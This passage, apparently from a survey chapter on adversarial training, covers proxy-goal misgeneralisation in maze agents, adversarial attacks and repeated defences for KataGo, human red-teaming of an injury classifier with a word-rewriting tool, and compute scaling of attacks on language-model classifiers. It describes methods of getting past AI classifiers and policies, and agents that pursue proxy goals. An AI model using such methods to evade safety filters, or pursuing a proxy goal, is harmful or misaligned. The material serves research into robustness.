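In a separate, shorter experiment, replacing ACCEL's edits with an equal number of new random mazes lowered its score from 79% to 58%, so the edits account for much of its advantage. Replacing its random edits with those of a trained editor gave only 74%, which suggests that random edits are good enough. These tests measure whether a policy can navigate difficult mazes, but they include no proxy goal that the policy could pursue by mistake.

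### Two theorems about proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the same methods to help with proxy goals. On most training levels, any policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On the rest, here called *separating levels*, some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ of the true return. Separating levels make up a small fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment distribution $\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}$.

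The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises average return but in practice stops a little short of the maximum. Let $\varepsilon$ be that shortfall, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

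$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

The policy is good enough to pass as trained but does badly when deployed. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a fraction $\beta$ of levels.

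The second theorem is about training that minimises the worst-case regret. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret,

$$\max_{\theta} G(\pi;\theta) \leq \min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta} G(\pi';\theta) + \varepsilon$$

then for any deployment distribution over the same set of levels,

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

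A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and its average regret in deployment is also at most $\varepsilon$. This proof doesn't depend on the proxy goal, so developers don't need to know what it is.

Suppose 1 training maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, always 20 steps from the mouse. A mouse that goes only to the corner loses 0.98 on each of those mazes, which lowers its average return by 0.00098. If training stops once the average return is within 0.001 of the best possible, it can end with this policy. If every maze in deployment has its cheese away from the corner, the mouse earns almost nothing, when it could have earned 0.98.

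A regret-maximising adversary would choose the separating mazes, where the same policy's regret is 0.98, about a thousand times the loss in its average return. Even if the adversary raised their share of training to only 1 in 10, a policy that ignored them would lose 0.098 on average, which would give a much stronger training signal to change it. A policy whose worst-case regret was within 0.001 of the lowest possible would lose at most 0.001 on any maze.

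The first theorem shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the ordinary training objective, not how often training will find one. The second theorem depends on a very good adversary. If the adversary's levels fall short of the worst case by $\delta$, the guaranteed loss rises to $\varepsilon + \delta$. In the example, an adversary that never finds a separating maze could have a $\delta$ of 0.98, which makes the guarantee worthless.

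The guarantee also weakens if the policy can't see the whole level. If a prize is behind one of two unmarked doors and there is only one attempt, no policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy that needlessly loses 0.5 on every ordinary level therefore has the same worst case as a much better one. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that this can stop learning too early, because the adversary keeps choosing levels on which the policy cannot improve. Their refined objective let learning continue on other levels.

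### Three maze tasks

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three tasks on grids of 13 by 13 squares, based on those of Langosco and colleagues:

- *Cheese in the corner* rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese. In separating levels, the cheese is at a random position.
- *Cheese on a dish* usually has the cheese and a dish in the same square. In separating levels they are apart, and reaching the dish ends the episode without a reward.
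- *Keys and chests* rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is usually sensible. Separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that collects too many keys wastes time.

The experiments varied the share of separating levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested every policy on separating levels. Random training drew new levels from this mixture throughout. The two adversarial methods, level replay and ACCEL, drew from the same mixture but selected which levels to store and replay. ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse, but in the main experiments they could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

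Each adversary used one of two regret estimates. The practical one is the best return the policy has ever achieved on a level minus its current average return. The other uses the exact best possible return, which can be computed only because the tasks are simple. For keys and chests, computing it means checking 21,600 possible collection orders per level.

The table gives the smallest share of separating levels at which policies generalised correctly under random training and under the strongest adversary. The smallest nonzero share tested was 1 in 100,000.

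| Task | Random training | ACCEL with exact regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | about 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Keys and chests | about 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

On the two cheese tasks, the other adversaries' results fell in between. With cheese in the corner, all of them generalised correctly at a share of 1 in 100, and some did so at lower shares. Level replay with the practical estimate was the weakest overall.

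ACCEL, the best adversary, needed few separating levels from its random draws. Under the published settings for the cheese tasks, random training covered about 1.6 million levels, including about 160,000 separating levels when their share was 1 in 10 and about 16,000 when it was 1 in 100. At 1 in 100,000, ACCEL's random draws would have included only about 16 in all of training, but it could store those, make edited copies and train on the copies many times. Much of the benefit evidently came from repeating rare levels once they turned up.

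Longer random training was not a good substitute for adversarial training. On the dish task, the researchers extended random training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 1 in 1,000 levels was a separating level, the policy gradually stopped misgeneralising. When separating levels were rarer, it still did worse than policies trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million steps.

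The thresholds depend on details of each task. To make the dish more prominent than the cheese, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's input. With a single encoding, even random training was fairly robust at small shares. CoinRun agents improved greatly with 2% of coins moved, while the mouse needed about 10% of its cheese moved, so a developer couldn't use these figures to decide how much variety a different system needs.

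Average scores can also hide remaining weaknesses. The researchers tested policies in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some policies had blind spots, positions where the mouse failed to get the cheese although it succeeded elsewhere.

### Where the adversaries failed

On keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than random training. The estimate reflects a missed opportunity only if the policy has done better on the same level before. Suppose the mouse opens one chest out of a possible three because it spends its time collecting keys. If it has never opened more than one on that level, its estimated regret is about 0, although its true regret could be nearly 2. The policy is less likely to get a high score by luck when the maze has only three chests, so the adversary underestimated regret on the levels that mattered. The same error affected level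 replay less, apparently because level replay has less freedom than ACCEL to multiply levels with high estimated regret.

The same weakness could affect any policy that consistently pursues a proxy goal. If a mouse always runs to the corner and never comes across the cheese, its best return and its current return are both 0, and the maze looks unsolvable. The practical estimate works only if the policy sometimes succeeds by chance. A separate antagonist, as in PAIRED, might help, but only if it has not learned the same proxy goal.

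An adversary also can't help if it has no way to produce separating levels. When the training distribution contained none, neither level replay nor the main version of ACCEL had any to find. When edits could move the cheese to a random position, ACCEL filled its store with separating levels and generalised correctly, even with none in the original distribution. A version that could move the cheese but usually put it back in the corner did worse than the main version, because its edits tended to undo the rare separating levels it had found. The choice of edits must therefore give some weight to the situations that matter, like the guess with a grain of truth in the theory of catastrophes.

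### What the search costs

Both adversarial methods run the policy on many levels just to score them. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' settings, they ran an average of two scoring batches for each training batch. Level replay used both on new levels, while ACCEL used one on new levels and the other on edited ones. All methods trained the policy for the same number of steps.

| Task | Training steps | Extra steps for scoring | Time, random training | Time, adversarial methods |
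|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cheese task | 200 million | about 400 million | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Keys and chests | 400 million | about 800 million | 60 minutes | 110 minutes |

This comes to about 3.1 million scored levels for each cheese task, and each level took at least one agent evaluation. The amount of simulation tripled, but the time only doubled because scoring runs don't require updates to the policy. All times are for a single A100 graphics processor. The main experiments took about 1,200 processor-hours, and the follow-up experiments took more than twice that.

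ACCEL's editing adds relatively little to the number of steps that level replay takes. In the maze experiment in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, ACCEL took 369 million steps in total and level replay took 327 million, for the same number of policy updates.

The search would take much more work if separating levels were much rarer. Regret determines which levels to keep, but the first separating level still has to come from a random draw or a lucky edit. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, ACCEL draws its first after about 100,000 attempts on average. At one in a billion, it would need about a billion attempts, more than 600 times as many new levels as it drew in an entire cheese experiment. The failure predictor for the simulated humanoid avoided much of this work by rating starting poses before running the policy. Regret-based methods would need a similar way to screen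 levels, or edits that can create the rare feature directly.

### What the results assume

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct even on rare levels. If a developer mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that went there would have no regret for the adversary to find. In a maze, it is easy to check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But outside simple games, rewards may well be least reliable in unusual situations, because developers had fewer of those in mind when they wrote the reward function.

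They also assume that a simulator can produce the separating levels before deployment. Learned simulators could widen the choice of levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies level replay to a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment responds and can then generate practice situations. But such a model is probably least accurate in situations missing from its training data, which are often the ones an adversary needs. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the same replay rule and describes level replay as widely adopted.

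Other researchers try to use a policy's training history to predict which goal it will pursue in a new environment. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, many with several stages, and tests each on over 250 off-distribution environments. This test is much broader than three maze tasks, but it also depends on researchers' ability to build environments in which the possible goals lead to different behavior.

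## Go programs: repeated rounds of attack and defence

In the board game Go, the adversary can only choose legal moves as the policy's opponent, whereas in the mazes it could change the environment itself. Go is a favourable test of adversarial training in other ways too. The best programs play far better than people, and every game has a clear winner. A perfect player would be impossible to exploit, so robustness need not reduce ordinary strength. Researchers also know in advance of one serious weakness, which novices can easily learn to defend against.

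*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but new adversaries defeated all three.

### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

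Tseng and colleagues studied KataGo, a strong open-source program that learned by playing against itself, or *self-play*. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A tree search then plays out promising sequences and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it plays. More visits make the program stronger but slower.

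With only 64 visits a move, KataGo's December 2023 network has a higher estimated rating than the best human on record. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) exposed a weakness in KataGo by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. The adversary's network had about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million, and it is such a weak player in general that amateurs beat it.

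The adversary wins with a *cyclic attack*. It sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo judges the ring safe until it is too late to save it. A human would capture the small group inside the ring first. In Christiano's terms this is a benign failure, because KataGo is still trying to win but misjudges the position.

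Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page of game records, lists his 14 wins in 15 games against a top program on a public Go server and his win against KataGo at 100,000 visits.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The defended program never lost to the original adversary.

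Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program. This raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computation as the defence. The 92% must refer to fewer than 4,096 visits, since no adversary won more than 75% of games against these defended networks at 4,096 visits. The table gives each adversary's total training computation as a share of the KataGo network's, followed by its win rates.

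| KataGo network | Adversary | Share of computation | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| May 2024 | larger cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |

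The *gift attack* in the table exploits a different kind of failure. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position. It makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal. The attack becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits, because the trap is only a few moves deep and a longer search finds it.

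In February 2024, Wu added training positions from both adversaries that had beaten the December network. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary against the May network. This took 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics card), less than 1% of the compute used to train the May network. The new adversary used a larger, longer ring and won most of its games even at 65,536 visits.

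Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Copying the previous cyclic variant had taken more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that someone has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting with the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. They repeated two steps nine times:

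1. Fine-tune KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stops rising. KataGo plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
2. Fine-tune the adversary against the new version of KataGo, raising KataGo's visits as the adversary improves.

KataGo never trained against the ninth adversary, which served only as a test.

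The defence worked well against adversaries that KataGo had already trained against. At 256 visits, each version quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary, and it kept beating the earlier ones, whose games remained in its training data. However, its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries' strategies were very weak. The final version was also somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network, though it was still clearly superhuman.

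The ninth adversary, trained with 26% of the computation used to train this final version, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained two adversaries without using the intermediate versions of KataGo or the adversaries from the nine rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and the other started from the finished original.

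| Adversary | Share of computation | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh, from the early version | just under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Fresh, from the finished original | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

At low visit counts, nine rounds of defence made little difference. The adversary that started from the early version won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended network. It also learned a cyclic attack on its own.

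The defence gave more protection at higher visit counts. The same adversary plateaued after 1,401 GPU-days, winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The final version is still not safe at 4,096 visits, because the ninth adversary won 59% of games there. A plateau may also be temporary. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

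Weak adversaries also made some intermediate versions look safer than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly when KataGo used 16 visits or more, so a developer who stopped after the eighth round might have concluded that the defence had worked. The ninth adversary beat every earlier version, even at 4,096 visits. The eighth version probably looked robust only because its adversary got stuck during training.

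### What the computation shares include

The shares compare *attack compute*, the computation spent on finding failures in a finished policy, with all the computation behind that policy. Most of the latter taught KataGo to play Go in the first place. The final version's total of about 28,300 GPU-days consists of

- 21,700 for the original 2022 network,
- 6,300 for the original adversary and the eight that KataGo later trained against, and
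- 280 for retraining KataGo.

The *defence compute*, the extra computation spent on making KataGo robust, was therefore about 6,600 GPU-days. The fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about 21% of the defence compute rather than the headline 5%. Attack still took less computation than defence, but by a smaller margin.

The ninth adversary's 26% is also hard to interpret, because most of its 7,337 GPU-days went into the earlier adversaries it was built from, and that work also counts towards the defence. The ninth round took only 1,005 GPU-days, but an outsider would not have the eighth adversary to start from. The two adversaries without this advantage both did badly at 4,096 visits. Nine rounds may therefore give useful protection against an outsider with a similar budget, provided KataGo searches heavily. The effect of a larger budget is unknown.

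Over nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. Each attack took about 570 GPU-days on average, so finding another hundred at that rate would take about 57,000, more than two and a half times as many as training the original network took.

The first round's attack took 238 GPU-days, and the ninth took 1,005. Christiano's illustration of the search problem supposed that each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, and at that rate the ninth attack would have taken about 61,000 GPU-days. But the researchers stopped some of the later rounds when the adversary could beat KataGo only at low visit counts, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how the difficulty grew.

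### Changing the network

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer mainly combined information from neighbouring points. Because a ring can stretch across much of the board, this design seemed a plausible cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

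The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days, and the attack used 467% as much computation when the original adversary's training is included. The result is still good evidence that convolution does not cause the vulnerability, and the transformer became more vulnerable as it grew stronger.

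The error can depend on a single stone. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer gave White about an 80% chance of winning when Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was correct. The program also judged the original position correctly with 2,048 visits instead of 512.

Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with one that alternates the two kinds of layer. Each played 720 games against the original adversary, from openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of games and against the mixed network in 24%. However, the researchers did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's defended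 networks also did well against the original adversary before losing to new ones.

### Why the defences generalise poorly

Tseng and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that KataGo learns to handle particular rings but not rings in general. Much of the data fits this. Nearly all the successful adversaries used variants of the cyclic attack that differed in the ring's size, its position or the stones inside it. A person who can beat one variant can almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo kept losing to new ones.

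The training did generalise somewhat, though. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the final nine-round version, which had not trained against it. Resistance to that adversary improved over the first four rounds and then levelled off. These results may overstate the benefit, because the adversary was unusually specialised and built almost the same shape every time.

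The second explanation is that self-play provides too little variety. A program that plays only itself may never explore certain positions, so its errors in judging them may go uncorrected. The transformer's result is consistent with this but does not test it, because the transformer also learned by self-play. A game the transformer lost to a professional is stronger evidence, because it showed that two quite different networks had developed a similar weakness through self-play. The transformer misplayed a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed until the developers added positions from that opening by hand.

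Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play does not fully explain the weakness. They trained their networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still usually lost to the cyclic attack. Rings of stones are probably rare in human games as well, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness in both cases.

Wu gives a similar account in an interview published in March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is normally safe if it encloses two separate spaces, which players call eyes. A common rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones fails when the group loops back on itself. Wu thinks the network relies on patterns like this one, which work for ordinary groups but not for rings. Adding examples to the training data corrects most cases, but rings can combine with other features of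 a position in so many ways that some combinations will always be missing.

### Newer networks and other games

Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the new networks, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' finding still stands, although the newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. Someone would need to train new adversaries against the current networks to find out how much has changed.

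Finding attacks took most of the computation in the nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues recommend developing more efficient ways to find them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a policy fails, without needing a trained adversary. A fast search like this could supply many more failures to train on, provided it finds the ones that matter.

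Their other suggestion is to train against a wider range of opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) offers some evidence from a card game. It compared two groups of agents trained the same way, except that one group played more games against fixed opponents and fewer against copies of themselves. That group did better against all four outside opponents (a random player, a hand-written program and two language models). It also finished near the bottom of a playoff among the trained agents, so the extra variety seems to have made it somewhat weaker against skilled play. None of the outside opponents had trained to exploit the agents, so this was a much easier test than the one KataGo failed.

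Adversarial training can be even less effective when the adversary does not have to follow the game's rules. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed legal actions from agents playing small poker games. In one test, this did 2.3 times as much damage as removing actions at random, and further training under the attack did not restore the agent's performance. KataGo, by contrast, learned to beat nearly every fixed adversary it trained against, usually within a few dozen GPU-days.

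## Text classifiers: human searchers, model size and compute

The rules of Go determine who has won, but when a policy works with text, a person often has to read the result to judge it. People sometimes search for the failures too, as they did in a 2022 project that Christiano had proposed and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, carried out. The project is dated because its models were tiny by current standards, but Redwood recorded how many minutes people needed to find each failure.

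### A filter for injuries

Ziegler and colleagues began with a language model that took three sentences of a fan-fiction story and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the new sentence described a character being injured. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The team counted it as a catastrophe whenever the classifier let through a sentence that described an injury, and they wanted this never to happen.

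Paid contractors served as the catastrophe oracle and labelled every example by hand. The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a story excerpt and its continuation. The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different adversary:

- *People working alone* wrote snippets that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. They produced 1,492 training examples.
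- *A language model*, GPT-3, paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
- *People with a rewriting tool* produced another 4,904.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements that fitted the sentence, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor could then lower the score one word at a time while checking that the text still described an injury.

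The oracle was a weak point, because many of the supposed failures were borderline or not failures at all. The human searchers were told to submit only injurious snippets, but the labellers marked just 46% of the hand-written training examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious.

### Minutes per failure

The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

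| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier. But with the tool, they could break the final classifier in little more time than they had needed to break the original without it.

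Doubling the search time took about 18,900 adversarial examples. Around 4,000 of the tool-assisted snippets, including some the team held back for validation, were injurious. At 13 minutes each, these alone would have taken nearly 900 hours. If every further set of rounds doubled the search time, a contractor with the tool would need a full working year to find a failure after about twelve more sets. Later doublings may well take more examples than the first.

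Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each let two of the injurious snippets through. The test was too small to detect a moderate change, since two misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340.

Much of the filter's reliability came from its strict threshold. The system discarded any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This reduced quality little because the generator could write another sentence. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality.

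The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier would cost about $10,000 by labelling random text and about $8 by using a contractor with the tool. The two methods find different failures, though, because contractors could write the continuation as well as the story, and so could submit sentences that the generator would almost never produce.

Retraining seems to have introduced few new weaknesses. Ziegler and colleagues found that the final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had beaten earlier versions, while the rewrites that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the original classifier, a character had lost his only hand, while the worst of ten for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had already died. One researcher rated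 all the snippets without knowing which classifier each had beaten.

### The team's reassessment

The team later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first public summary had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave the passage a 0.1% chance of being injurious.

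The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which encouraged borderline examples instead of serious ones. Many contractors found a simple tactic and reused it, and the tactic kept working because the team updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites rather than the injuries in them, though not very well, since at an ordinary threshold of 50% it still classed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as safe.

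Because of these mistakes, the team did not consider the project good evidence that adversarial training fails. The project does show that a few rounds with a small model and a loosely defined catastrophe are not enough.

The task also limited what the team could learn. A classifier that misses an injury has usually misunderstood the text, which is a benign failure in Christiano's terms. A larger model would probably miss fewer injuries without any adversarial training. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself. A model would then have to know how to describe an injury in order to fail.

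### Larger models need fewer examples but more computation

Human searchers are too slow to compare dozens of models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first released in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues used automated adversaries to study how model size affects attack and defence. Their main experiments turned Pythia, a family of open language models, into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They repeated some tests on the newer Qwen2.5 family, with adversarial training on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

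The classifiers had six tasks: spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two assistant conversations, choosing the more harmless, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. The adversaries only inserted a short string of meaningless text. This doesn't change the correct label, since spam with a few odd words at the end is still spam, so nobody has to judge the result. The *attack success rate* is the share of examples that a classifier gets right before the attack and wrong after it.

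Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. In classifying film reviews, the same attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in the word-length task.

The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds:

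1. The adversary attacks 200 training examples, using the current classifier, and adds the results to a pool.
2. The classifier trains on 1,000 examples, a mixture of clean text and attacked text from the pool. The selection favours recent attacks and those that do the most damage.
3. The next round repeats this with a somewhat longer search.

The smallest Pythia model was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, so that each used a similar amount of computation. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more training it fell below 5% at every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas making several of the simulated robots more robust considerably reduced their ordinary reward.

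Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more total computation, because each search or training step runs the whole network.

### When both sides double their compute

Longer searches worked better against every classifier, with or without adversarial training. Howe and colleagues summarise the relationship as

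$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attack compute, and $c$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the classifier and the attack. While success is rare, the formula is close to $\rho = c\,\kappa^{a}$. If $a$ is 1, twice the compute gives twice the success rate. On this curve, defence can make success rare at a given budget, but no budget makes it impossible.

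To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much attack compute $A$ it took to reach a 2% success rate on a single input after different amounts of defence compute $D$. The results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

with $s$ below 1 at every model size. Suppose $s$ is 0.8. Doubling the defence compute then makes the attack only 1.74 times as expensive, so an attacker who also doubles has about 15% more than is needed to stay at 2%. After ten doublings on both sides, the attacker has four times as much as is needed.

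This result is about growth rates, and an attacker can still need more compute than the defender. In one spam test, the researchers used 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute for adversarial training. An attack that used a tenth of that amount on each input succeeded half the time before the training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. An attacker would therefore need more than ten inputs per success on average, which would take more compute than the training did. The defender's training also protects against many attackers, each of whom needs their own compute, although one success may be all an attacker needs.

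As models got larger, attackers needed more compute relative to what the defender had used. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. No model in the study reached that point, and the largest is small by today's standards.

### Attacks that differ from the training

Defences carried over to some new attacks better than others. Training against the strongest adversary also protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. During training, the adversarial string always came at the end of the text. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

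Moving a string is a small change compared with the difference between a training environment and the real world. The results suggest that larger models generalise further beyond the attacks they were trained on, but that this generalisation is still limited. The low attack success rates at the end of training therefore apply mainly to attacks similar to those used in training.

### How defence compute grows with model size

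Howe and colleagues showed that larger models take more computation to defend, but not how quickly the amount grows with model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated the growth rate from their published data. Canale preregistered the analysis, fixing the target, the code and the decision rule before looking at any outcome.

It covers eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each one, Canale added up the compute that adversarial training used, including the search, until the attack success rate fell to 10% or lower. The rate also had to be that low at the next checkpoint, and accuracy on ordinary text had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. The test adversary searched for up to twice as long as any adversary in training. For a model with $N$ parameters, the compute needed was

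$$B(N) = k\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $k$ is a constant. On the spam task, $\alpha$ was 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

A model ten times larger therefore needs $10^{0.60}$, or about four times, as much defence compute. The interval runs from 2.6 to 6 times. The number of training examples falls as $N^{-0.42}$, so the larger model needs about 38% as many, but each example takes about ten times as much computation. The product, $0.38 \times 10$, is again close to four.

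All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so a model ten times larger took ten times as much compute to pretrain. Defence compute grows only fourfold over the same range, so it falls by 60% as a share of pretraining compute. The table shows the two ends of the range. The shares are Canale's, and the totals use the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per training token.

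| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.6 million | 2.6 billion |
| Pretraining compute (operations) | about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Defence compute as a share of pretraining | about 0.3% | about 0.03% |
| Defence compute (operations) | about $4 \times 10^{16}$ | about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ |

Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models are less compute-efficient to defend refers to the last row, which rises about 34-fold, while Canale's conclusion that "scaling helps" refers to the row above, which falls tenfold. A developer who has already paid to pretrain a large model will probably care more about the share.

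Canale's exponent is also compatible with the attacker's advantage when both sides double their compute. That advantage appears at a fixed model size, whereas Canale increases model size and holds the length of the attack fixed. Each attempt on a model ten times larger then takes the attacker about ten times as much compute, while the defender needs only about four times as much. This fits Howe and colleagues' observation that larger models improve the defender's position.

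### How firm the exponent is

The estimate does not depend much on the target attack success rate. It is 0.58 for a target of 5% and 0.47 for 20%. Leaving out any one model size gives values between 0.55 and 0.66. The exponents for the other tasks were lower, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths. After a correction for multiple analyses, the word-length result was too uncertain to classify under Canale's rule.

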